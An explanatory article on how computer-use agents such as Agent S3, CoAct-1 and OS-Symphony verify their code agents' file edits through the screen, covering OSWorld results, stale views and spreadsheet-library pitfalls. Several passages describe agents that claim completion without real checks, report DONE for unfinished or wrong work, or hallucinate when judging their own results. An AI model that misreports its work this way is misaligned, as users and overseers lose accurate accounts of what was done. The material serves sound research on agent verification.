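# Checking an agent's code and file edits through the graphical interface

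## Agents that use both the screen and code

A computer-use agent is an AI system that does tasks on an ordinary computer by reading screenshots and issuing mouse and keyboard actions. Given a request such as hiding every spreadsheet row that contains "N/A", the agent opens menus, clicks and types until it declares the request done. Many such agents can also hand part of the work to a code agent, a component that writes and runs short programs in Python or in the shell (the computer's text command line). The code agent changes files directly, usually without touching the application's windows. This is quick and exact, but the screenshots may show no change. Several designers therefore require a screen check, in which the agent opens the edited file or the running application and looks at the result before it may finish.

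### The loop

The graphical user interface (GUI) agent operates the windows, menus and documents that a person sees on the screen. In each cycle, the model receives a screenshot and picks one action (a click at some coordinates, a typed phrase or a keyboard shortcut), and a small program carries out that action on the machine. The model then receives a new screenshot, and the cycle repeats. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the Agent S3 system, writes the choice of action as a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, I)$, where $I$ is the user's instruction, $a_t$ is the next action, and $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t)$ is the history of every screenshot $o$ and action $a$ so far. The run ends when the agent picks a "done" action, which is its completion claim, picks a "fail" action, or reaches its action limit.

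The formal name for this set-up is a partially observable decision process. The computer's full state includes every file, setting and open document, but a screenshot shows only what is in view, so the agent has to infer the rest.

### Why designers added a code agent

Clicking is slow and error-prone. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding all the images in a set of nested folders, resizing them and compressing them into one archive. A script can do this in a few lines, but the GUI requires a long series of clicks and drags, any of which can land on the wrong icon.

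Some rough arithmetic shows why length hurts. If each action succeeds 98% of the time and nothing ever corrects a mistake, a thirty-action task comes out right about 55% of the time. Real agents do notice some of their misses and recover, so this overstates the problem. Still, Song and colleagues found that their system failed more often on tasks that took more actions. (Harder tasks also take more actions, so compounding slips can't explain all of that.)

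Precision is another reason for an agent to use code as well as the screen. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *OS-SYMPHONY* that the models that turn a description like "the cell under March" into screen coordinates still perform poorly on small targets. They considered giving their agent dedicated commands for jobs like setting a spreadsheet cell's value, but left them out because calling the code agent worked better.

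Systems differ in how they call the code agent. In CoAct-1, a planning model called the orchestrator assigns each subtask to either a "Programmer" or a "GUI Operator" and gets back a summary and a new screenshot. In Agent S3, the GUI agent calls the code agent directly, as one of its available actions alongside clicking and typing, so there is no orchestrator.

In Agent S3, a call to the code agent starts an inner loop. The code agent receives the task, a screenshot taken at the time of the call, and the results of any programs it has already run in this session: the status, return code, printed output and any error messages. It then either writes another program or ends the session with DONE or FAIL. After the initial screenshot, it receives only text from the terminal, so it can confirm that a file contains the right numbers without seeing how the document will look to the user.

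### What the code agent added on OSWorld

Nearly all the measurements come from OSWorld, a benchmark that XLANG Lab released in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on an Ubuntu Linux desktop and involve office programs, a browser, a mail client, a media player, an image editor, a code editor and the operating system. About a hundred of them span several applications. Most papers omit eight tasks that need Google Drive credentials, which leaves 361.

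Scripts grade the agent by inspecting the state in which it leaves the machine. Song and colleagues describe each grader as a logical combination of 134 hand-written checks. For example, a pass might require that an exported file exists, that its checksum matches and that an email was sent. The agent's own report of whether it succeeded does not affect the grade, except on deliberately impossible tasks, where the right answer is to declare failure.

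Humans score about 72% on OSWorld, but some failures on the benchmark were caused by faults in the benchmark itself. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says that a team of about ten people spent two months working through some 300 reported problems, including spreadsheet formulas that the scripts marked wrong although they were equivalent to the expected ones. The repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, isn't perfect either. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had people re-examine 35 cases that the scripts had counted as errors, the reviewers upheld only 12, so differences of a point or two on this benchmark deserve little weight.

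Three groups have measured what the code agent contributes by running their system without it, a kind of experiment known as an ablation.

| System | Date | Models | Code only | GUI only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoAct-1 | August 2025 | o3, o4-mini, computer-use-preview | 35.73% | 50.68% | 60.76% |
| Agent S3 | October 2025 | GPT-5 | – | 57.9% | 62.6% |
| OS-Symphony | January 2026 | GPT-5 | – | 57.42% | 63.61% |

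CoAct-1 is the only one of these with a code-only run, and its results differ widely by type of task. On office tasks, code alone solved 40.88% and the GUI alone 43.50%, while the two together solved 64.80%. A gain that large means the two methods made up for each other's weaknesses. On everyday tasks in the browser, mail client and media player, code alone solved only 16.17%. On operating-system tasks, the GUI-only version did better than the combined one, 79.16% against 75.00%, but that group has only 24 tasks, so the difference is a single task.

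The Agent S3 figures compare two versions of the same flat design, one with the code agent and one without, each with a limit of 100 actions. Adding code also cut calls to the language model from about 41 to 35 per task and the average time from roughly 19 minutes to 15. OS-Symphony's experiment used a limit of 50 actions, and for the GUI-only run its designers removed both the code action and every mention of it in the prompts.

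These agents' scores vary from run to run, so some of the gains could be luck. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results board, reports a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs for Agent S3 with GPT-5. Gains of five or six points are therefore probably real, but the difference between them is too small to mean much. A bigger limitation is that all three experiments removed the code agent. None kept it and removed the inspection of its work, so they don't show how much a screen check helps.

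These scores are now out of date. Agent S3 slightly exceeded the human score in December 2025, but only by attempting every task ten times and having another model choose the best attempt. Intelligence-Indeed Agent, a framework that uses coding actions, leads Yutori's August 7, 2026 copy of the leaderboard with 90.2%. Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, follows with 86.0% using the GUI alone. VLAA-GUI, another system with a code agent, scored 76.3% in April.

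A model that only clicks and types now scores 25 points higher on OSWorld than CoAct-1 does with both the screen and code, so an agent no longer needs code to do well on the benchmark. Code may still help the highest-scoring agents, but the top two, which are four points apart, are different systems. Without a run of the same system with its code removed, we can't tell how much the code contributed.

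Attention has been moving to OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 72.6% for the model, up from 65.7% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The average task took Astra about 40 minutes and Sol about 75. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published two months later, claims further gains in computer use.

### One document in three forms

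Even with higher scores, agents still need to check the screen, and the check is easy to get wrong, because a document open in an application exists in three forms at once: the file on disk, the copy the application read into memory when it opened the file, and the picture on screen, which the application draws from the copy in memory.

When a person works alone, the file on disk, the application's copy in memory and the picture on screen rarely differ much. Typing changes the memory and the screen together, and saving updates the file. A code agent typically uses a programming library to edit the file on disk without going through the application, so the memory and the screen don't change with it. Suppose a spreadsheet is open in LibreOffice Calc, a free alternative to Excel, and one cell should change from 100 to 250.

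| Event | On disk | In memory | On screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calc has the file open | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The code agent writes the new value | 250 | 100 | 100 |
| *Then either:* the GUI agent closes Calc and reopens the file | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| *Or:* the GUI agent saves from the old window | 100 | 100 | 100 |

After the second event the edit is correct and the screen shows the old number. This is a stale view. A GUI agent that takes it at face value will conclude that the code agent failed. The last row is worse, because saving from the old window writes the old copy over the new file and destroys a correct edit. (Some applications warn before they do this. The agent still has to read the warning and choose the right button.)

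Agent S3's instructions require the GUI agent to close and reopen the entire application to see the code agent's changes, because an open application may not show them and reloading the file isn't enough. The GUI agent has followed the task one click at a time, so when the application reopens, it sees sudden changes in the document that no click explains. Yang and colleagues describe interpreting these changes as a burden on the agents, and give that as a reason for all the agents in their system to share one verification procedure.

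The file can also be out of date while the screen is current. If the GUI agent has typed text into a document but hasn't saved it, the text is in memory and on screen but not on disk, so a code agent that opens the file will work from the old version. Even an up-to-date screen doesn't show everything in the file. The window shows perhaps forty rows of a spreadsheet that may have thousands, and a cell that displays 13% may hold 0.126.

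The benchmark's graders mostly check files on disk. For a typical document task, the script compares the saved file with a reference copy. An agent can therefore pass while its window still shows an old version of the document, or fail because it never saved edits that look correct on screen.

### Steps, budgets and the rule

Reopening a file and scrolling through it uses up steps, which are the actions an agent takes. The number of steps allowed per task is the agent's budget, and researchers usually report OSWorld results for budgets of 15, 50 or 100 steps. CoAct-1 solved 39.81% of tasks within 15 steps, 56.38% within 50 and 59.93% within 100, but raising the budget to 150 added less than one point.

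A system with a code agent has two budgets. The outer budget limits the GUI agent's steps over the whole task. The inner budget limits how many rounds of writing and running programs the code agent gets within one call, and it is 20 in both Agent S3 and CoAct-1. Step counts are hard to compare across systems because each system defines a step differently. The code-only version of CoAct-1 averaged 1.14 steps per solved task, so it almost certainly counts a whole coding session as one step. In Agent S3, by contrast, every click used to verify the code agent's work on screen counts toward the outer budget.

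When a code agent session ends in Agent S3, the GUI agent receives a report of what the code agent ran, how the session ended and what to look for on screen. An ending of DONE means only that the code agent judged its own work complete, based on text in a terminal, so accepting it without checking the screen saves work but can miss errors. The code agent is instructed to reopen the file with code and verify the change (a read-back), which will catch an edit that was never saved to disk. But the same model interprets the request and checks the result. If it misread which column the user meant, the read-back will only confirm that it filled in the wrong column as it intended.

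OS-Symphony's orchestrator compares the code agent's result with the state of the GUI, and redoes the subtask by clicking if the two don't match. In Agent S3, the GUI agent's prompt requires it to verify results through GUI actions before claiming completion, and includes the instruction "NEVER trust code agent output alone."

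## From the code agent's report to the screen check

Agent S3's rule against trusting the code agent comes with a procedure. The GUI agent calls the code agent, gets back a report with a checklist, opens the file to compare it with the list, and may finish only if the result is right. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues print the prompts for each stage, so readers can follow the whole hand-off in detail. Simular, the company that built Agent S3, lists a successor, Agent S4, under October 2026 in its timeline *Our frontier research* (2026). *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (2026) describes how Agent S4 evolves the interfaces that agents work through, using their experience on practice tasks, whereas people wrote Agent S3's rules by hand.

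### The call

The GUI agent can hand the code agent the whole task or one piece of it. Its prompt recommends the code agent for data manipulation, calculation and bulk edits, and reserves charts, pivot tables, print settings and complex formatting for the GUI. When the GUI agent hands over the whole task, it must pass on the user's instruction word for word. The prompt gives no reason, but a paraphrase can easily drop a detail such as a sheet name, and the code agent couldn't tell it was missing. For a smaller piece, the GUI agent has to write the description itself, so any misreading ends up in the code agent's instructions.

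In *gui agents*, the Python package for Agent S3, local code execution is off by default. The option that turns it on carries a warning that it runs arbitrary code on the user's machine.

### Rounds of code and feedback

Suppose the GUI agent makes the call at step $t$. In round $k$ of the session that follows, the code agent works from

$$c_k = (I, o_t, F_{1:k-1}),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $o_t$ is the screenshot from the moment of the call, and $F_{1:k-1}$ is the terminal feedback from all the earlier rounds: each program's status, return code (by convention, zero if it ended normally), printed output (stdout) and error messages (stderr).

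Under its prompt, the code agent is supposed to find the file, read it thoroughly, change it and then do the read-back. If the read-back fails, the agent returns to editing and rewrites the program. Each round should hold one small program, and nothing carries over between programs, so each one has to load the file again. This is a little wasteful, but it makes the read-back more useful because the last program reads what is on disk rather than a copy an earlier program held in memory.

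The read-back should cover the values and also the data types, number and date formats, decimal separators and styles listed in the prompt. It should also cover headers, fonts and borders, which the code agent is instructed to leave alone unless the user asked for a change. Before returning DONE, the code agent must print the contents of every file it modified.

The code agent is also instructed to work out from the screenshot which document is open and modify that file in place, creating a new file only if the task requires one. This is sensible because users generally want their own file changed, but it means that the edited document is usually open in a window that the edit didn't update. The GUI agent should therefore expect a stale view after a successful session on an open document.

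If the code agent uses up its rounds without returning DONE or FAIL, the session ends as BUDGET_EXHAUSTED. The GUI agent gets a report however the session ends.

### The hand-off report

A separate model call, the summariser, turns the session into a short account. Its instructions are to describe in neutral language what the code agent attempted and what resulted, without judging success or failure. It must also state whether the task appears complete, which is hard to do without judging. If the session modified any files, the summariser must add a checklist of which files changed, what they should now contain, and how to confirm it. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give the example of opening report.csv and verifying that it has 12 new rows.

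The GUI agent then receives a new screenshot and a block of text containing

- the instruction that the code agent worked from,
- the number of rounds used and the number allowed,
- the reason the session ended,
- the summary and checklist, and
- every program the code agent ran, with its terminal output.

All of this goes into the GUI agent's history, so it stays available at later steps. The full record is useful because the summary is only one model's account of another model's work. If, according to the summary, the code agent deleted the rows without a date, the GUI agent can read the program to see which column it tested.

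A checklist item is useful only if the GUI agent can check it against a screenshot. Suitable items include a row count, the value in a named cell, or the first and last values in a column. An item such as "confirm that the data is correct" doesn't tell the agent what to look for.

Even a precise checklist is limited by the code agent's understanding of the task. The GUI agent's prompt allows it to claim completion only if the results match "expectations", but doesn't specify whether those are the user's or the checklist's. The prompt also instructs the agent to make sure "the specific requested action" has been performed, so the safer reading is that the agent should check the results against the user's request and use the checklist as a guide to where to look.

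If the result is wrong or the code agent failed, the prompt instructs the GUI agent to finish the job with GUI actions. It doesn't suggest sending the work back to the code agent.

### Why the application has to close

Agent S3's close-and-reopen rule clears a stale view by making the application read the edited file from disk. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report no test of the claim in the prompt that reloading the file isn't enough, and the rule is stricter than some programs need. LibreOffice, for example, has a Reload command that reads the file from disk again. A full restart probably helps by covering more cases. Some programs read their settings only when they start, and a GUI agent that always restarts the program doesn't have to identify them.

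The greater danger is that the GUI agent will save the stale version from its open window and overwrite the code agent's edit. It could do this by pressing Ctrl+S before closing the window, which is a natural precaution. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues saw runs in which the GUI agent failed to recognise the code agent's changes and overwrote them.

LibreOffice has a safeguard against this. In *Warning message when saving files on local disk*, a post on its help forum, a user quotes a dialog headed "Document has been changed by others", which warns that saving will overwrite those changes and gives the option to save anyway. The wording is unhelpful to an agent because the "others" here are its own code agent. The warning may sometimes be spurious, since the user was also getting it for files on a laptop with no internet connection, where nobody else seemed to be editing anything. But an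 agent that saves anyway after a code edit will lose the edit.

If the document has unsaved changes when the agent closes the window, LibreOffice asks whether to save them. After a code edit, the agent should choose "Don't Save", even though "Save" is normally the cautious choice, because saving would overwrite the code agent's edit. If the unsaved changes include work that the GUI agent did before the call, "Don't Save" loses that work, so neither choice is safe. The GUI agent can avoid this by saving before it calls the code agent, but Agent S3's guidelines don't mention that.

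Leaving the old window open isn't safe either, at least on OSWorld. For some document tasks, the grading script brings the document's window to the front and presses Ctrl+S before it compares the file with the reference copy, so edits count even if the agent didn't save them. If the window still holds the old version, the same keystroke could overwrite the edited file after the agent has finished, unless LibreOffice's warning blocks the save.

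Following the rule can also do damage in some programs. Thunderbird, the mail client in OSWorld, rewrites its preferences file when it exits. If the code agent edits that file while Thunderbird is running, closing Thunderbird undoes the edit, so the GUI agent has to close the program before the code agent starts work.

Restarts can also mislead Agent S3's reflection model, which comments on whether the run so far is going to plan. Its prompt therefore states that restarted applications and documents with fewer lines may be legitimate results of the code agent's work.

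### A worked example: keeping the morning's records

The sample checks in Agent S3's prompts are for a file filtered to keep only the records from 06:00 to 12:00. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give only the wording of those checks, so the example run below uses invented data.

Suppose readings.xlsx is open in LibreOffice Calc. It has a header row and 240 records in time order, one sensor reading every six minutes for a full day. The user asks the agent to keep the records from 06:00 to 12:00 inclusive and delete the rest. This is a bulk data job, so the GUI agent passes the request unchanged to the code agent.

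| Round | Code agent's move | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the file named in the window's title bar | Return code 0; one path |
| 2 | Tries to read the sheet | Return code 1; error: the spreadsheet library is missing |
| 3 | Installs the library and reads the sheet | Return code 0; 240 records, with times in column A |
| 4 | Deletes the rows outside the range and saves the file | Return code 0; 61 records kept, 179 deleted |
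| 5 | Loads the file again and prints its contents | Return code 0; 61 records, from 06:00 to 12:00 |
| 6 | Returns DONE | – |

The failure in round 2 does no harm. The error message goes into the feedback, and the next program deals with it. Round 5 is the read-back. The GUI agent then receives this report:

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | The user's request, word for word |
| Rounds | 6 of 20 |
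| Ending | DONE |
| Summary | The session removed 179 of 240 records from readings.xlsx in place. The header row is unchanged. A second reading of the file found 61 records. |
| Checklist | Close Calc and reopen readings.xlsx. Expect a header and 61 records in rows 2 to 62. The first time should be 06:00 and the last 12:00. |
| History | Five programs and their output |

The screenshot sent with the report still shows the old sheet, which starts at midnight, so the GUI agent follows the prompt and restarts the application before it judges anything.

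| Step | GUI agent's action | New screenshot | What the agent can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calls the code agent | Old sheet, first time 00:00 | Nothing yet, because the view is stale |
| 2 | Closes Calc | Desktop, with no question about saving | The window held no unsaved changes |
| 3 | Opens readings.xlsx | Header, then 06:00 in row 2 | The range starts in the right place |
| 4 | Presses Ctrl+End to jump to the last cell | Last record in row 62, at 12:00 | There are 61 records, and the range ends in the right place |
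| 5 | Declares the task done | – | – |

If the window shows about forty rows at a time, the screenshots from steps 3 and 4 together cover the whole table. With thousands of records, they would show only the two ends of the column, and the agent would be relying on the records being in time order.

Suppose the code agent had read "to 12:00" as excluding the 12:00 reading. It would have kept 60 records, and the checklist would have listed 60 as the expected number and 11:54 as the last time. The reopened sheet would have matched the checklist. The GUI agent would have caught the mistake only by going back to the user's request, which included 12:00.

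The reopened file might instead still have all 240 records, perhaps because the code agent edited a copy in another folder. The GUI agent would then have to select and delete rows 123 to 241, do the same with rows 2 to 61, and save. Deleting the lower block first keeps the upper block's row numbers from shifting. Saving is safe at this point because the window has just loaded the file from disk.

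Real checks can be shorter than this one. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues show a run in which the task was to hide rows that contain "N/A". The GUI agent verified the code agent's changes and declared the task done at step 3. If their numbering includes the call to the code agent, the GUI agent had very few steps in which to close the application, reopen it and look around, so it may have done less than the prompt requires.

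### CoAct-1: the planner looks, the operator clicks

In Agent S3, the same agent reopens the file and judges what it sees. CoAct-1, by Song and colleagues, separates these jobs. Its code agent, the Programmer, sends the orchestrator a written summary but no screenshot. To see the result, the orchestrator has to send the GUI Operator to reopen the file and navigate to the right place. When the Operator stops, the orchestrator gets a screenshot and must judge it. The orchestrator's prompt forbids it to let the Operator check any result, because the Operator often hallucinated when it checked its own work.

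For the sensor readings, the orchestrator might instruct the Operator to close Calc, open readings.xlsx and go to the last record. It would check the returned screenshot, then call the Operator again to show the top of the table. Each call uses one of the orchestrator's 15 rounds and can take up to 25 GUI actions.

The orchestrator sees only the last screenshot from each subtask. Song and colleagues describe how this can fail when the GUI Operator makes the edits. The operator mistypes a value in one cell, scrolls down the sheet and stops, so the final screenshot doesn't include the bad cell. An agent that receives every screenshot, as Agent S3's GUI agent does, has a chance of noticing the error when it happens.

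CoAct-1's instructions about reopening are looser than Agent S3's. The orchestrator must have the Operator reopen the *file*, but the instructions don't mention restarting the application, and the Operator is prompted to keep applications open and not to close a window unless told to. So the orchestrator needs to explicitly ask the Operator to close the window first. If it only asks the Operator to open readings.xlsx, LibreOffice may bring forward the existing window, which still shows the old contents.

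The summariser's prompt is more detailed than Agent S3's. It requires the commands that the Programmer ran, excerpts from the terminal, the files and cells that changed, and any errors with their exit codes. It also requires separate lists of the checks that passed and the checks that remain (for example, reopening the file and confirming a particular cell), and it forbids speculation. However, CoAct-1's orchestrator gets only the beginning and end of long output, with a note of how many lines are missing, while Agent S3's GUI agent gets every program and all its output.

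When CoAct-1's orchestrator finds a mistake, it tells the Programmer to fix it, whereas Agent S3 takes the opposite approach. Another script is often the better repair for a large spreadsheet, since an agent correcting a thousand cells by clicking will probably introduce new errors. However, CoAct-1 clears the Programmer's working memory after each subtask, so the Programmer has no record of its earlier attempt. The orchestrator has to explain what was on the screen and what should be there instead.

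### OS-Symphony: a second reader

OS-Symphony, by Yang and colleagues, is closer to Agent S3. Its orchestrator operates the GUI itself, and the orchestrator's prompt labels the check of the code agent's work "MANDATORY". The code agent follows much the same routine of finding, inspecting, modifying and verifying, and it too must supply instructions for the check. The code agent's prompt also requires it to return FAIL when a task is impossible, for instance because the file doesn't exist, and never to fabricate something that would appear to satisfy the request.

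OS-Symphony gives the reflection agent a larger role. At every step, this agent reads the latest screenshot and a condensed history of the run, and classifies the run as on track, off track, completed or infeasible. An off-track verdict includes an error type, such as "Code Error", which applies when the screenshot after a code call shows that the code agent's work is incorrect. The orchestrator has to read the verdict before it chooses its next action, and a Code Error means it should recover from any damage and continue through the GUI.

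The screen check gives the system a second chance to notice a bad edit, but the check is not very independent. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues used a single model for the orchestrator, the reflection agent and the code agent. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of screen, it will probably do so in every role.

The published prompts also have no rule about closing and reopening a document after a code edit. Right after a code call on an open document, the latest screenshot probably still shows the old version. A reflection agent that applied the definition of Code Error literally would then report one for a correct edit, and the orchestrator would start redoing the work in the outdated window. Yang and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

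It can't have been common, because the Code Error label was rare. In a full OSWorld run with GPT-5 and a limit of 100 steps, the reflection agent reported a Code Error on 20 of about 6,130 steps. It reported a GUI Error, meaning a click or keystroke that failed, on 1,164. Part of the difference is that most steps are clicks and keystrokes. The code agent may also have seldom made mistakes, or the reflection agent may have seldom noticed them. Human experts reviewed 100 of the GUI Error reports and found that about 90 were right, but Yang and colleagues describe no such review for Code Errors. Code Errors also lack a dedicated detector like the one for GUI Errors, a model that compares the screenshots before and after each action.

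### Who trusts whom

| | Agent S3 | CoAct-1 | OS-Symphony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the result | GUI agent | GUI Operator | Orchestrator |
| Judges the result | GUI agent | Orchestrator | Orchestrator, after reading the reflection agent's verdict |
| Repairs a bad edit | GUI agent, by clicking | Programmer, with new code | Orchestrator, by clicking |
| Must reopen after a code edit | The whole application | The file | No published rule |

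Agent S3's design assumes that the GUI agent can reliably tell whether an edit is right and fix it by hand if it isn't. It gives little weight to the code agent's report and doesn't let the code agent try again after a failed check. This suits small repairs in a visible document, but not the large jobs that the prompt sends to the code agent, because the GUI agent delegated those jobs to avoid doing them by clicking, which was the worse method.

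In CoAct-1, the orchestrator plans the task and judges the result. The Operator can act on the screen, but its assessment of the result doesn't count, and the orchestrator's prompt warns that it often makes mistakes. The Programmer can be wrong too, but it is still the best candidate to correct the error. This division fits the models that Song and colleagues chose. The orchestrator runs on o3, a strong general reasoning model, while the Operator runs on a model that OpenAI trained specifically for computer use. If one model filled every role, there would be less reason to trust the orchestrator's reading of the screen over the Operator's.

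OS-Symphony has another agent read the same screen as the orchestrator, because the orchestrator may miss some problems. The orchestrator must adjust its plan to that agent's verdict, so a mistaken Code Error can lead it to repair something that was never broken.

All three systems still rely on the code agent's side to report what changed and, usually, to suggest where to look. If the code agent accidentally changes a second sheet and the report omits it, nothing directs the GUI agent to that sheet. CoAct-1 and OS-Symphony partly address this by telling the code agent not to change anything outside the request. CoAct-1's Programmer must also write test cases to confirm that it followed this instruction, but this relies on the component that made the mistake to find it.

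The check also depends on the GUI agent or orchestrator following its prompt. None of the three papers describes a mechanism that blocks a completion claim made without a check, so if an agent reads DONE in the report and immediately declares the task finished, it breaks the rule, but the run still ends.

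## Which errors a screen check can catch

An agent that skips the screen check still has the code agent's read-back, so the screen check is worth doing only if it catches errors that the read-back misses. A read-back is least likely to catch an error when it repeats the step that caused it. For example, if a program edits the wrong copy of a file, the next program, written by the same model with the same path, will open that copy and find the edit in place.

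In a screen check, the GUI agent opens the document in the program that the user will use. That program reads the file with its own code, calculates the formulas and draws the page.

| | Read-back | Screen check |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reading of the request | The code agent's | The GUI agent's |
| Which file | The path that the code agent edited | The document that the GUI agent opens |
| What software reads it | Usually the library that wrote it | The user's application |
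| Kind of evidence | Printed text | Screenshots |
| Which model judges | The code agent's | Often the same one |

A little probability shows why the differences matter. Let $R$ mean that the read-back misses an error and $S$ that the screen check misses it. The share of errors that get past both is

$$P(R \cap S) = P(R)\,P(S \mid R).$$

Suppose the read-back and the screen check each miss 30% of errors (an invented figure). If the misses are independent, 9% of errors get past both checks. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, 30% get past, and the screen check adds nothing. The screen check's value therefore depends on $P(S \mid R)$, its miss rate on errors that the read-back has missed. A fairly poor screen check can still be worth having if it catches errors the read-back misses.

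### When both checks fail together

$P(S \mid R)$ is close to 1 when both agents misread the request in the same way. Suppose a user asks for sales by quarter, and the company's fiscal year starts in April. The code agent adds up calendar quarters, the read-back confirms the sums, and the GUI agent sees a table with four quarters and nothing that looks wrong.

Using one model for both jobs or relying on the code agent's checklist makes this more likely. Using two different models helps only partly, because neither may know when the company's fiscal year starts.

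A screen check can still help when the same model does the work and checks it. A model that left some data out of a chart may detect the gap when it views the chart, because the image is new evidence. It is much less likely to flag an interpretation that it would produce again.

### The wrong file or sheet

The code agent often finds a file by searching the disk, and a search for budget.xlsx may return one copy in Documents and another in Downloads. If it edits the wrong copy, the read-back still passes because it checks that same copy. The GUI agent catches the error when it reopens the user's copy and sees the old figures.

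A screen check can catch an edit to the wrong copy of a file only if the GUI agent opens the document that the user had open. If it follows a path in the code agent's report, it will open the same wrong copy and find the edits that the report describes. A window's title bar may show the file's name without its folder, so the agent may have to check the document's properties to tell two copies apart.

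The same thing can happen with sheets. Agent S3's prompt suggests openpyxl, a Python library for Excel files, for spreadsheet edits. Code can use openpyxl's "active" sheet instead of naming one. In a new workbook, this is the first sheet unless the programmer changes the setting, according to openpyxl's *Tutorial*. In an existing file, it is normally the sheet that was in front at the last save. If the user has since moved to another tab, the code agent will edit a sheet the user isn't looking at, and a read-back that also uses the active sheet will confirm the edit.

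### Formulas without results

A formula cell in an Excel file can hold both the formula and the result a spreadsheet program last calculated for it. openpyxl writes only the formula. Its documentation page *Simple Formualae* [sic] states that the library "never evaluates formula".

When the code agent reads the cell back with openpyxl, it gets a formula such as =SUM(B2:B13), which looks right. It can ask for the stored result instead, but there isn't one until a spreadsheet program has calculated the formula. If the numbers in column B are stored as text, SUM ignores them and the total comes out as 0. The GUI agent can see that 0 as soon as it opens the sheet, but the formula in the read-back still looks right.

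Formulas written through openpyxl need English function names, commas between arguments, and a special prefix for functions that Microsoft added after the original file specification. If the code agent gets any of these wrong, the application will probably show an error such as #NAME? in the cell, but the read-back returns the text exactly as the agent wrote it.

Saving with openpyxl can also affect formulas that the code agent never touched. In *Formulas are becoming blank*, a report on openpyxl's issue tracker, a user changed two numbers on one sheet and saved the workbook under a new name. The data-analysis library pandas then read the formulas on a different sheet as missing values, although it had read the original file without trouble. This probably happened because openpyxl saved the workbook without the formulas' stored results.

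A screen check can hide this problem, because LibreOffice Calc calculates the missing results when it opens the file. The sheet looks complete, but the results are written to the file only if the GUI agent saves it. If the agent closes the window without saving, another program that reads stored results will still find blanks.

The result of a screen check also depends on the viewer. XlsxWriter, another Python library, stores 0 as the result of every formula and sets a flag for the application to recalculate when it opens the file. According to XlsxWriter's *Working with Formulas*, this generally works in spreadsheet programs, but some simple viewers and PDF converters can't calculate formulas and will show the zeros. A GUI agent that checked the file in such a viewer or converter would reject a correct edit.

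### Content that disappears when a library saves the file

An .xlsx file is a compressed archive of smaller files, which hold the sheets, charts, images and styles. To change even one cell, openpyxl loads the parts of the archive it supports and, on saving, writes a new archive from them, so anything it didn't load is lost.

openpyxl's *Tutorial* warns that this happens to shapes, such as text boxes and arrows, if a program opens a file and saves it under the same name. An older page, openpyxl's *Simple usage*, gave the same warning for images and charts, so the damage depends on the version. By default, the library also drops macros and any formatting that applies to only part of a cell's text. If a program uses openpyxl to copy a sheet, the images and charts don't come with it.

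Objects that survive may also change. *Too much information lost when saving workbook*, an undated report on the same issue tracker, lists altered chart colours, missing axis labels and single coloured words that had lost their colour. It also describes saving turning every formula into a plain value, which happens when a program loads a workbook in results-only mode and then saves it. The sheet would look the same on screen until someone changed an input and the totals did not update.

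The independence argument is strongest for lost content. A code agent that uses openpyxl to compare the workbook before and after the edit won't detect the missing text box, because the library didn't load it from either version. A GUI agent with a screenshot from before the edit can see that the text box is gone, but it won't notice a loss on a sheet it never opened.

The code agent could also do the second check without the screen, by listing the contents of the archive before and after the edit, or by using LibreOffice to convert the workbook to a PDF and comparing the pages. Both methods would expose many of the same losses. But the code agent has to suspect a particular kind of damage before it can write a test for it, while a GUI agent looking at the page may notice damage that nobody anticipated.

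### Layout faults

A presentation file records a title's text, font and box size, but the application works out the line breaks when it draws the slide. Code can therefore confirm that the new title is in the file and that the font size is unchanged, even when the title's last line runs over the picture below it on the slide. Similarly, a correct number in a spreadsheet can appear as a row of # signs if its column is too narrow.

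Some experimental evidence suggests that looking at the result helps with layout. *APEX* (2026) describes a system that edits academic posters through code, then uses visual feedback to review and adjust the result. Removing the review step made results clearly worse, especially in visual consistency. The review doesn't take place in an open application, so this finding supports looking at the result but doesn't favor any particular way of doing it.

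### Settings that have no effect

Code agents often change an application's settings by editing a configuration file. Suppose the user wants larger text in the code editor VS Code, and the code agent adds a line for "editor.fontsize" instead of "editor.fontSize", with a capital S. The file is still valid and the read-back finds the new line, but VS Code doesn't recognise the setting, so the text stays the same size. An edit also has no visible effect if the code agent makes it in the configuration of a user profile that the application isn't using.

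The closest published case involves a GUI edit. Yang and colleagues gave OS-Symphony and Agent S3 a task that required changing the orientation of some slides. Both tried the Properties panel first, and the screen didn't change. Agent S3 concluded that the edit had worked, so it stopped. OS-Symphony's reflection agent reported that the slides looked the same as before, so the orchestrator tried another method and completed the task.

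An unchanged screen after a code edit is weaker evidence of an error until the GUI agent has restarted the application, because the screen may still show the state from before the edit.

### A DONE report for unfinished work

A code agent may stop early because its output doesn't show that work remains. Agent S3's prompt suggests that the code agent show only the first 50 lines of a long text file when it prints its finished work. If a program that cleans up a customer list stops at line 300, those 50 lines will look fine, but a GUI agent that jumps to the end will see the untouched entries.

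The code agent may also miss part of the request. If the user asked for a corrected report and a PDF copy, the code agent might correct the report, verify the correction thoroughly and omit the PDF. A screen check would catch this only if the GUI agent reread the request, because opening the report would show a correct document.

### Two cross-checks by OS-Helix

OS-Helix is a single model, trained to choose for itself between GUI actions and code. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Helix*, describe two successful runs in which it made an edit by one method and checked it by the other. (The lead authors are also those of the OS-Symphony paper.)

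In the first run, the model had to make a clustered column chart showing sales and the cost of goods sold (COGS). It created the chart with code, but when it looked at the spreadsheet on screen, it saw only the sales columns, so it went back to code and added the missing series. A read-back of the file could also have caught the error, but only if the model had thought to count the series, whereas the gap was visible on screen.

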